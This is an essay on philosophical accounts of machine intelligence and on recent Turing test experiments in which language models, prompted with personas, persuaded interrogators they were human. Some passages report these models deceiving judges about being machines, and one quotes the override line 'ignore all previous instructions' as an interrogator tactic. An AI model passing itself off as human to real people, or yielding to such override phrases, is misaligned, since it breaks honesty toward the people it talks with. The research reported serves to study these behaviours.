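Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if whether something falls under it depends partly on how certain observers respond. The usual example is colour. On a response-dependent theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red in daylight. A white wall under a red lamp is not red, because red lamplight is not a normal condition, and a colour-blind man who can't tell the tomato from a lime is not a normal observer. So people can still be wrong about a thing's colour. The theory is attractive because quite different mixtures of light can look the same shade of red, and it is hard to say what they have in common without mentioning the people who see them.

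Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing’s test and the philosophical implications*, builds a similar account of intelligence:

1. Start with the colour formula and put "intelligent" for "red". A thing is intelligent if and only if it appears intelligent to normal observers in normal conditions.
2. Drop "only if", because Turing allowed that a thinking machine might lose the game.
3. Take the normal condition to be an imitation game with no restriction on subject.
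4. Take the normal observer to be an average interrogator. Turing excluded experts on machines.
5. Add "in the actual world", because Turing cared about machines that somebody could build.

On this view, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. It appears intelligent if it fools interrogators at least as often as a man posing as a woman does. If Turing held this view, he needed no further defence for replacing "Can machines think?" with a question about the game, because a machine that does well in the game satisfies a condition for thinking.

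Proudfoot finds the same move in what Turing wrote about originality. Ada Lovelace had said in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed but never completed, could not originate anything. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can originate things with whether they can surprise us. He admitted that some surprises don't count, since machines often surprised him only because he had calculated carelessly. But if a machine did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say it had originated something. This fits Proudfoot's reading, but it also fits a simpler one, in which a teacher's surprise is only evidence that the idea did not come from the teacher.

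A behaviourist uses the interrogator as an instrument for measuring what the machine does. For Proudfoot, the machine's behaviour no more makes it intelligent than the light leaving a tomato makes the tomato red. An ordinary game can't show this difference, because the interrogator sees only typed words, and two machines that type the same words will get the same reaction. The difference appears with other observers. If a population found something mechanical in every typed sentence, even those written by people, a behaviourist would say that a machine which talks well is as intelligent among them as it is among us. In her early article *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot held that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is intelligent. Her later papers put more weight on Turing's phrase about the properties of the object, and she now argues that intelligence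 can be real even though it depends partly on us.

Block's look-up machine is a counterexample to behaviourism but not to Proudfoot's criterion, which applies only to the actual world, where no such machine can exist. A behaviourist could add the same restriction, so this advantage is not specific to response-dependence. If engineers did build the machine, average interrogators would take it for a person, and it would be intelligent by Proudfoot's criterion however it worked.

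### Which response, and whose

The interrogator in the game decides which witness is human, not which is intelligent. With colour, the relevant response is that the thing looks red, which matches the property exactly. An interrogator may think a witness brilliant and name it as the machine for that very reason. This is no objection to Proudfoot, because her condition is only sufficient for intelligence, not necessary. Her theory does have a problem if an interrogator names a witness as human without finding it intelligent. Judges in recent tests often go by style and manner, and one who picks a dull witness because of its spelling mistakes has not found it intelligent in any interesting sense. Proudfoot's theory needs interrogators who pick the human by looking for thought, and the rules don't guarantee that they will.

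A more familiar worry is that the theory makes intelligence relative to an audience. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1995 that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer". Proudfoot answers that not every observer counts, as with colour, and that the game guards against bias. It hides the machine, so the interrogator can't be prejudiced by its appearance. It also puts a person beside the machine, so an interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will see one in both witnesses, and over many games the tendency should cancel out. This corrects for a general tendency to see minds, but not for a tendency to see them behind one kind of talk, such as the whimsy that won the first Loebner contest, if the machine specializes in it and the person does not.

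In his doctoral thesis, Gonçalves called the emotional concept "mathematically empty" because nobody could use it to build an intelligent machine. He warned that engineers would look for the easiest way to get the right reaction. Proudfoot replies that anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine also needs to know when they have succeeded, and that a test can show this without specifying how to build the machine. She also doubts that canned remarks would do well in an unrestricted game. The Loebner contests support this doubt, since programs did no better once judges could ask whatever they liked.

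The average interrogator is harder to define than Proudfoot allows, because the average changes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which US adults named the technology that first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%). An average interrogator in 2026 has probably read a good deal of machine-written prose, whereas the judges of 1991 expected computers to be literal-minded. The same program might therefore appear intelligent to the average interrogator of one year but not of a later one, and it would be odd to say that the program had lost its intelligence. Colour doesn't have this problem, at least not noticeably, because current events don't change people's eyesight. Proudfoot could keep the standard constant by describing an ideal interrogator, but the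 obvious way to improve an interrogator is to teach them how to recognise machines, which makes them the kind of expert Turing excluded.

### Opinion is not the response

Some readers think Turing meant that society decides whether a machine is intelligent. The philosopher Shlomo Danziger holds that for Turing a machine counts as intelligent once human society perceives it as a potentially intelligent being, and that the game would help people see machines this way. Proudfoot rejects this reading, citing Turing's texts. Turing called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to answer whether machines can think. In the 1952 broadcast he also expected people to watch a machine do something impressive and say, "I wouldn't call it thinking", so he would not have relied on a game to change that reaction.

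Her distinction is sound whichever reading of Turing is correct. If a government convinced everyone that tomatoes are blue, people would call them blue, but tomatoes would look the same as they do now. Similarly, opinion about machines could change in either direction without changing how interrogators react when they don't know which witness is the machine.

### What happens when somebody understands the machine

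If, as in the 1948 passage, the temptation to see intelligence in a thing disappears once we can predict its behaviour, then whether it is intelligent seems to depend on our ignorance. Turing noticed this problem himself. In 1952 he said that when we see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work", and that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand.

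Proudfoot's criterion avoids the problem by leaving experts out. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, finds this uncomfortable, because knowing more about a thing ordinarily makes you a better judge of it. Suppose an AI researcher knows how a program works and therefore denies that it thinks. On Proudfoot's account, the researcher is wrong only because an average interrogator, who knows less, would disagree.

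Wheeler's remedy starts from a different kind of response-dependence, one that fits water better than colour. It works like this:

1. People picked out water by how it looks, feels and tastes, long before anybody knew any chemistry.
2. They took it for granted that the stuff they were picking out had some underlying nature.
3. Chemists found that its nature is H<sub>2</sub>O.
4. The chemistry now has the last word. An odd sample of H<sub>2</sub>O that didn't feel wet to us would still be water, and a liquid that merely resembled water would not be, just as fool's gold is not gold.

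On this model, an interrogator who judges a machine intelligent provisionally classes it with other intelligent things, on the assumption that it shares their underlying nature. Wheeler takes this nature to be a pattern of computation, not a physical substance, so Martians made of different stuff could share it. The expert can then be wrong about whether the machine has the right pattern, which is a separate matter from the novice's opinion. We can also withdraw the verdict if we look inside the machine and find that it lacks the pattern.

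Wheeler claims another advantage. Saying that a thing is red if it looks red is not circular, because a sensation of red is not itself red. But judging that a machine is intelligent is itself an exercise of intelligence, so an account of intelligence in terms of such judgements seems to presuppose what it explains. Proudfoot might answer that her criterion covers only computers, while the judges are people. That avoids the circularity, but we then need a separate account of what makes the judges intelligent, and it is natural to ask why that account shouldn't cover computers too.

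Wheeler's version has difficulties too. It is hard to reconcile with the 1952 discussion, in which Newman said that, if he understood the test, nobody was allowed to "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". By Proudfoot's account Turing agreed, and even Wheeler grants that he raised no objection. The larger difficulty is that nobody has discovered what intelligence consists of, as chemists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Nearly all the things we have so far called intelligent are people and other animals. If their workings set the standard, a machine that converses well by quite different means only appears intelligent. If we broaden the standard to include other mechanisms, we have to decide how far, and intuition about cases seems to be the only guide. In practice Wheeler's test is also much like Moor's, in which a pass justifies a conclusion that later discoveries may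 overturn.

One experiment gives some idea of how much an explanation changes people's reactions. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 470 American adults in November 2024, none with special knowledge of AI or computer science. One group watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. A second group watched a video that presented them as tools, a third watched one that presented them as companions, and a fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

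Explaining the mechanism did not change these ratings, but the companion video raised them. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later had the same result. This counts against a simple version of Turing's claim, that a little explanation removes the temptation to see a mind. But Turing was describing a person who can predict what the machine will do, and a five-minute video doesn't enable anyone to predict what a language model will do. The effect of the companion video is a bigger problem for response-dependence, since people rated the same technology differently according to the story they had just heard. A defender of that view can reply that a survey after a video is not the imitation game, where nobody tells the interrogator what to think of either witness.

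### The AI effect

People also seem to treat a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it, and then decide that it never needed intelligence. This tendency is known as the AI effect, and Gonçalves calls it the counterpart of the ELIZA effect. Chess is the standard example. In February 1996 the *New York Times* quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was then playing the world champion, Garry Kasparov: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

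Hofstadter's change of mind could be reasonable. Suppose you believe that an intelligent machine would have an even chance of beating a master and an unintelligent one a chance of one in a thousand. A win is then 500 times as likely from the intelligent machine. If you learn that a program can win by searching enormous numbers of positions, you should raise your estimate for unintelligent machines, perhaps to an even chance too, in which case a win is no longer evidence of intelligence. This discovery about chess doesn't imply that Kasparov wasn't thinking, because people can't search like that and have to find good moves in some other way.

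People's reaction to a machine is a bias when it doesn't depend on how the machine does the task. That was Turing's complaint about people who found every mechanical method "rather base". Probability theory supplies another check, because if a machine's failure at some task is a reason to doubt that it thinks, success has to be some reason to believe that it does. Someone who argued that machines don't think because they can't hold a conversation may decide, when one can, that conversation was never a good sign of thinking. They then have to give up the old argument too, because the earlier machines' failures were no evidence against them either.

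Discounting tasks one at a time can also mislead. Deep Blue only played chess, and explaining each narrow program separately shows only that each task by itself can be done without thought. It would not explain a single machine that did all of them. Conversation is harder to discount than chess for the same reason, and Gonçalves asks who, before the recent models, would have said that learning and using language needs no intelligence.

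### How people now speak about machines

Besides predicting how well machines would play the game, Turing predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves thinks this is partly why Turing used ordinary interrogators, since a pass would then mark a change in how the public sees machines. Proudfoot thinks it highly unlikely that Turing hoped to change usage, and his contempt for the Gallup poll supports her view. Either way, the prediction is about opinion, so polls are the right evidence for testing it.

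Hofstadter's remark suggests that it was wrong for the year 2000. The best recent figures come from *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), which surveyed 410 American adults in July and August 2024, balanced by age and sex to match the census. It asked questions such as "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of planning?", with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

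| What people rated | Average, 1 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten traits of intelligence, such as reasoning, knowing, planning and memory | 59 |
| Ten traits of experience, such as happiness, fear, guilt and hope | 12 |
| Conscious experience | 22 |

"Thinking" was not on the list, though "considering" and "reasoning" come close. An average of 59 is well short of agreement, and individual answers varied widely. Some respondents were evidently sincere. In another part of the study, they judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Those who rated ChatGPT more intelligent took the advice more often. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time.

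In a survey by Colombatto and colleagues, 43% of people chose the lowest point on the scale when asked whether ChatGPT is conscious. The paper counts the other 57%, everyone who chose 2 or more, as allowing some possibility that it is, but their average answer was only about 37 out of 100, so as a group they leaned towards no. In a survey thirteen months earlier, 33% had chosen the lowest point, which suggests that people were becoming less willing to see consciousness in chatbots even as the chatbots improved. Only the later survey included an advice task, but that can't easily explain the difference, since people who did the task first gave slightly higher ratings.

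People's judgments may not depend on how well they understand the machine, although Turing thought they did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of Americans in which those more familiar with AI systems were more inclined to attribute consciousness to them. This suggests that exposure alone won't remove the temptation Turing described, but it doesn't refute his 1948 passage, because someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works.

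Usage has probably changed more than opinion. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. Someone who says that the chatbot "thinks" the shop is closed may mean it no more literally than someone who says that a car doesn't want to start. But when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine made the bolder claim in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, few if any experts agreed, according to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. His claim, however, was about consciousness, which the public also doubts, so it is not a fair test of Turing's forecast about thinking. Someone who says today that ChatGPT can reason has considerable public support but should still expect somebody to contradict them, because philosophers and AI researchers remain divided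 over whether language models understand anything.

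## Language models pass the test, 2022 to 2026

Surveys ask people about systems they know to be chatbots, but the interrogator in a Turing test has to work out which witness is the machine. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, researchers had machines good enough to make that difficult.

An early trial was an online game called "Human or Not?". Each player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model playing a character, then guessed which it was. More than 1.5 million people took part. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that they guessed correctly in 68% of games, but in only 60% of the games against a machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) points out that players could also pretend to be chatbots, which caused some of the wrong guesses about people.

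Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran two-party games under tighter conditions. In early results reported by Communications of the ACM, GPT-3.5 passed for human in 14% of games, ELIZA in 27%, and real people in only 63%. Jones said the human score was low because players expected the models to be good and so suspected convincing people of being machines. With its best prompt, the stronger GPT-4 reached 49.7%, compared with 66% for people. In a later experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77% of the time.

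Scores such as 54% are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same judges believe real people are human. A three-party game provides that comparison, because each judge questions a person and a machine together. Machines had also done much worse in this format. In earlier three-party experiments, interrogators identified older language models more than nine times in ten.

### The San Diego experiments

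In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) reported 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The players were 126 psychology students at the researchers' university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player was the interrogator in four rounds and the human witness in four others. An interrogator could send each witness one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The typical game had eight messages, and the players got no feedback between rounds.

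The main machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each played with one of two prompts, the written instructions given to a language model before it starts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt and these two models as strong candidates after a pilot with five prompts and seven models. The main study used new games, so lucky results in the pilot could not inflate its scores. A version of ELIZA and GPT-4o with the basic prompt served as comparisons.

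| Machine witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat real people significantly more often than chance in both groups, but Llama did so only on Prolific. The students were better than the Prolific participants at identifying every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that shared knowledge helped them, such as the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Most of the students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

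Five minutes leaves little time for hard questions, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific and games fixed at fifteen minutes. The 396 games had a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

Temtsin and colleagues observe that nobody can tell whether the fall from 73% to 59% came from the change of model or the longer games. Llama offers a cleaner comparison because it played at both lengths against people from Prolific, and its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. A drop that large would occur by chance about one time in nine, but interrogators also did better against Llama in the longer games within the five-minute experiment. Extra time probably helps interrogators somewhat, though fifteen minutes was not enough for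 them to beat the machine.

### Why the experiment needed ELIZA

When researchers report that interrogators can't tell a machine from a person, they mean they looked for a difference and didn't find one. That can happen simply because the judges are bad at spotting machines, as the version of PARRY that replied at random showed.

Including ELIZA in the test helps check whether interrogators were merely guessing. They chose the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they can't all have been guessing, but this shows only that they noticed a very large difference. If everyone who met ELIZA either recognized it or guessed blindly, the guessers would be wrong half the time, and ELIZA's 23% win rate would mean that 46% of interrogators were guessing. Jones and Bergen found a different explanation in the transcripts. Many of the people who chose ELIZA had a reason, such as that the witness was sarcastic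 or that an AI would not be so rude, which suggests they were paying attention but had the wrong idea of what machines are like.

Even with a control, researchers may find no difference because they ran too few games. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 32 of 76 games. Jones and Bergen count this as not significantly below chance, but it is compatible with a true win rate from about 31% to 53%. If a machine passes whenever its score is not significantly below 50%, one with a true win rate below 50% is more likely to pass in a small experiment than in a large one.

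The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on either defence. Guessing pulls a win rate towards 50% but can't push it past that, and this model won 185 of its 254 games (73%). Jones and Bergen had decided in advance to test whether a machine could do better than people, though they knew of nobody who had required that for a pass.

### How a machine can seem more human than people do

Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can seem more human than a real person because interrogators cannot measure humanity directly. They compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and a real person may not fit their idea of a person. In 1991, one judge thought Cynthia Clay knew too much about Shakespeare to be human. In the San Diego games, the people answered as themselves, while the models had instructions about what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen suggest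 that the people might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

If two human witnesses played each other many times, one would probably also win more often, because of personality or writing style. There is no contradiction in a machine with a high win rate outdoing the typical human witness, just as a good novelist outdoes the typical writer.

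A win rate of 73% nevertheless means that the machine was distinguishable from a person. The interrogators had noticed a real difference between the witnesses but usually mislabelled them, so an interrogator who knew about the result could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. Llama's 56% is closer to the 50% expected if machine and person were indistinguishable.

Turing's benchmark was how often a man posing as a woman fools the interrogator, so a machine that does better than the man still passes. Temtsin and colleagues estimated this benchmark by running the man-and-woman game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The men fooled the interrogator in 21 of 37 games, or 57%. The estimate is rough, but GPT-5 and Llama came very close to it in their fifteen-minute games, and GPT-4.5 well exceeded it.

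### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about a sonnet, a sum and a chess position. In the San Diego games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61%, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they simply asked whether the witness was human. (A game could fall into several classes.)

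Interrogators rarely used the two methods associated with the most accurate verdicts. One was to say something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes. Joseph Weintraub had recommended typing gibberish to expose his own winning program in 1991, when the rules forbade it. The other was to try to override the model's instructions with a line such as "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen caution that the methods themselves may not have improved accuracy, since skilful interrogators may simply be more likely to think of them.

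Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the interrogators' least useful approaches. The models learned from a huge amount of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, and could draw on it in their answers. This counts against French's expectation, although nobody in these games used his prepared ratings.

Interrogators also had to explain their verdicts. The most common reasons were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many wrote that they could just tell, or "I don't know why, it feels right". These verdicts rested on intuition alone, and they were usually wrong when the witness was GPT-4.5 with its persona. One reason that went with accurate verdicts was that the witness didn't know something any AI should know, which suggests that a machine could fail by answering too well.

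The interrogators may have chosen their questions badly, or they may have been sensible. By 2025 anybody who had used a chatbot knew that it could do a sum or discuss a sonnet, so a good answer to such a question was no evidence that the respondent was human. Jones and Bergen favour something like the second explanation, and suggest that people have come to see social intelligence as the hardest human quality for machines to imitate. If so, the verdicts don't show whether the machine appeared intelligent, which is what Proudfoot's account requires.

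*A moral Turing test* describes experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by humans and some by language models. They identified the source better than chance but less than 75% of the time, using cues such as typing errors and length. Whatever the true source, they agreed less with the justifications they believed came from an AI. That is a good argument for Turing's insistence on hiding the witnesses, although the participants were not judging intelligence.

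### A prompt that doubled the score

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the basic prompt and 73% with the persona, a short description of a character. The model was the same both times, so the persona raised its win rate without making it more intelligent. GPT-4o and ELIZA had almost equal win rates, but hardly anyone would conclude that a model that can write working programs is no more intelligent than a keyword-matching program from the 1960s.

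Jones and Bergen argue that the pass still counts even though the prompt was important. Every AI system needs some instructions, and people wrote ELIZA's too. Without a prompt, a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being one. Developers could also train the persona into the model, and nobody would then think the result very different.

A prompt doesn't make a pass fake. The persona prompt contained no replies to the interrogators' questions, so the model had to produce its own. A spy who studies the habits of a foreign city before going there under cover still needs the skill to pass as a local. But a score that depends this much on the prompt is a poor measure of the model's ability. A low score is especially misleading, because a better prompt might have raised it.

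Bergen said in UC San Diego's account of the study that the models can appear human, but seem less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". In a later experiment in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned Turing test to a language model and asked it to suggest the prompt. The suggested prompt told the player to be a Finn between 18 and 35, write short and imperfect messages, forget details now and then, and avoid balanced arguments and lists. It gave the aim as being credible as an ordinary person, not seeming intelligent. So by 2026 a model could work out how to appear human, at least when someone asked it directly.

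Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail with this prompt because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, the final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer to match. The experiment included no simple program like ELIZA to check whether the judges could detect a machine.

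The results give some evidence that the judges weren't just guessing. Judgements based on what language models can and can't do were right more often than wrong, as were those based on memories, tastes and feelings, though by a smaller margin. Judgements based on language were mostly wrong. Sixteen judges gave colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human being in 23 judgements, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided, a much worse result than chance. These judges were native speakers with a clear but outdated idea of what a machine could not do.

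### Can tricks alone win?

If slang and misspelling are worth so much, perhaps the models won by tricks, as PC Therapist did with whimsy. Jones and Bergen accept that the interrogators' attention to style lends this some support, but deny that it can be the whole story. Their argument turns on the third player:

1. Every verdict compares the machine with a real person who is also trying to seem human.
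2. To win half its games, the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it meets.
3. A single superficial flaw, such as a stiff style, can be enough to lose a game.
4. Removing the flaw only stops the machine losing for that reason. To win, it still has to match the person in everything else.

The last step holds only if interrogators consider everything else besides slang. Someone who decides on slang alone will choose whichever witness uses more of it, and nobody had told the human witnesses to use any, so the trick works on that interrogator. The argument is therefore weaker when interrogators are less thorough, and in most of these games they asked nothing that would have been hard for a talkative program with a good style.

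With the same persona prompt, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Llama only 56% of the time, so the result depended on the model as well as the style. A fuller test would give the persona to models ranging from very weak to very strong. If only the persona mattered, they would all score about the same.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is best understood as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. In 1950 a machine would have been given away mainly by its lack of intelligence, so a test of humanlikeness was nearly a test of intelligence. Now that machines do well at sums and chess, other differences stand out, and intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass. This explains why GPT-4.5 could fail with one prompt and pass with another. Passing might still take a good deal of intelligence, even when the conversation is ordinary.

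### Six tasks and 72,191 tests

Another large study tested imitation in six tasks, three mainly about language and three about vision. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. The language tasks were captioning a picture, naming the word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The vision tasks included listing the objects in a picture and moving one's eyes around it. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then judged whether answers came from a person or a machine.

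The human judges did only a little better than chance. In the conversation task, they correctly identified people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, an average of about 57%. In the word association task, the average was 53%. But the judges were reading finished conversations on set topics between partners who had no reason to expose each other.

Zhang and colleagues had judges question a person and GPT-3.5 live, and the judges identified the machine every time. They could choose the subject, ask about family, or use chemistry jargon that a machine would understand but most people would not. GPT-3.5 also revealed that it was a machine by refusing some questions on the ground that it was an AI program. When the researchers tested Llama 3 70B with its safeguards switched off, the judges made some mistakes, although they improved as the exchanges went on. A model's trained behaviour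 can therefore matter as much as its ability, so the 100% result is a poor guide to what a model could do with different training.

Whether a machine can be distinguished from a person depends on the judge, and simple computer programs often did better than people. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard classifier on examples of human and machine answers. Without seeing the pictures, it recognized 83% of the machine captions, while human judges recognized 46%. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for human judges to detect in conversation and the easiest for the classifier, because its sentences had clear statistical marks of a machine that people did not notice.

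Thirty-three AI specialists were better than other people at recognizing machine answers, but no better at recognizing human ones. In the San Diego study, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted success. Both findings can be right, because using a chatbot every day, or believing that you understand it, is very different from working on such systems for a living.

Zhang and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure intelligence, and one of their comparisons supports that choice. Among captioning models, GIT scored higher than BLIP on the usual measure of accuracy, but BLIP imitated people better. If most people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a machine that makes the same mistake imitates them better than one that correctly identifies the dog.

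### Was this the real test?

Some researchers reply that no machine has yet passed Turing's test, because nobody has run it properly. Temtsin and colleagues tried to do so with GPT-4-Turbo. They put the players in separate rooms, excluded interrogators from computer science and philosophy, and set no time limit. Interrogators had to decide which of two players was the machine, and they were right in 36 of 37 games, after an average of about fourteen minutes. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes.

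This result is sound for the model they used, but it can't overturn the others. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and it was told to write in formal language, nearly the opposite of the persona that won in San Diego. GPT-4o without a persona lost 79% of its five-minute games there, so GPT-4-Turbo's heavy defeat is unsurprising. The time limit is also a doubtful explanation for the difference. In Temtsin and colleagues' own data, game length had no measurable effect on accuracy, and the interrogators who finished within five minutes were also right.

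Short typed games against one person, however, favour the machines. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that in group chats with several people and several language models, human players told people from models with 72% accuracy. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges were 73% accurate in spoken conversation. Jones and Bergen themselves propose games of an hour or more, expert interrogators, prizes for good judgement, and practice with feedback.

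A defender of the test can ask for all of these without changing the standard, since Turing thought that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance in an unrestricted game. But a defender can't fairly keep asking for harder conditions after each pass without ever saying which would be enough.

### Is the test to blame?

Others take the passes as proof that the test was bad. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls it a test of the observer's gullibility. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) proposes replacing it with a new benchmark. Such arguments often rest on an unstated premise that language models are not intelligent. If a language model passed and language models don't think, it follows that the test is unreliable, but the test was supposed to help decide whether they think.

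The judges who picked GPT-4.5 as the human were more misinformed than gullible. As Proudfoot argued, a general readiness to see minds applies to both witnesses, so the machine would be chosen only about 50% of the time. These judges instead had definite expectations that were wrong, as did the Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language. Misinformed judges can learn, as the public has presumably learned by now that an AI can be rude.

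The better arguments against the test as a measure of intelligence are that the score doubles when the persona changes, that a machine can fail by knowing too much, and that interrogators rarely ask questions that require much thought. None of them assumes anything about whether the models think.

Gonçalves names six common criticisms of the test, including that it encourages fooling people and that passing it teaches nothing about AI, and traces them largely to Weizenbaum's reinterpretation of the test. On this account, ELIZA's success changed the question from whether a machine could learn to converse to whether it could deceive. The criticisms may have arisen that way, but they can now also rest on the results of the San Diego games, where the models were told to deceive.

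A group writing in *Science* in August 2026 wants to stop judging machines by their likeness to humans. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, the group wants evaluators to ask whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or merely dependent, and whether its use benefits society as a whole. These are good questions to ask before putting a machine to work, but they don't replace Turing's, since a system could do well on all of them whether or not it thinks.

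### Does a pass support intelligence?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that it does, and they treat the Turing test results as part of a larger body of evidence. The four are a philosopher, two specialists in computing and data, and the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test study. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning real competence in each. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has, or a human way of thinking. It also doesn't require a body that can act, since people didn't think Stephen Hawking less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthetic speech.

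The paper then sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the level of the Turing test. The next includes gold medals in olympiads for school students and doctorate-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. The paper argues that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because we don't require it of one another. It concludes that we now have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent", in a passage quoted by Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers.

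This argument depends very little on a Turing test pass. It treats the pass as a minimum requirement, and someone who rejected the test would still have to explain the olympiad medals. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a different doubt. It argues that human-level intelligence is a collection of related abilities rather than a single thing, so the answer to whether a machine has it may be yes in one sense and no in another.

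This objection is strongest where machines have some abilities but lack others that usually accompany them in people. If a person can talk well about rock climbing, we assume that they have climbed, or at least have talked a lot with people who do. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among climbers, in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. We can infer a person's other abilities from a sample because we know which human abilities go together. Dennett's quick-probe assumption was that machine abilities would go together in much the same way, but we have to find out which ones do, and a few minutes of conversation isn't enough for that.

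*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* holds that models have beaten the test as Turing conceived it, but that the test is only one piece of evidence among many. This is probably the most common position among researchers. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that the models also do well on other tests from psychology, such as false-belief tasks, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. Researchers can now look for the mechanisms behind these performances, as they did with Claude's arithmetic. Moor would have welcomed such findings as further evidence, which Turing's interrogator could not have obtained.

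### Proofs and conversation

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. A new proof has several advantages over a conversation as evidence of intelligence. Anyone with the training can check it line by line, and often a computer can too, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether the prover seemed friendly or used slang. Nobody can have stored the answer in the machine in advance, because nobody knew it. Finding a proof after others have failed for years is also something we would readily call intelligent in a person.

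A proof is limited as evidence of intelligence because it is only one kind of achievement. People thought chess required intelligence until Deep Blue won by searching, and a sceptic can suspect that mathematics will go the same way. That suspicion would be reasonable if a machine could produce proofs and do nothing else. Conversation answers it, because the examiner can move from the proof to any other subject. The examiner can ask which step was hardest, what goes wrong without the second assumption, how to explain the idea to a twelve-year-old, and why the child might be bored. This is Turing's oral examination, and it still distinguishes a machine that understands its result from one that only prints it, at least as well as it does with students.

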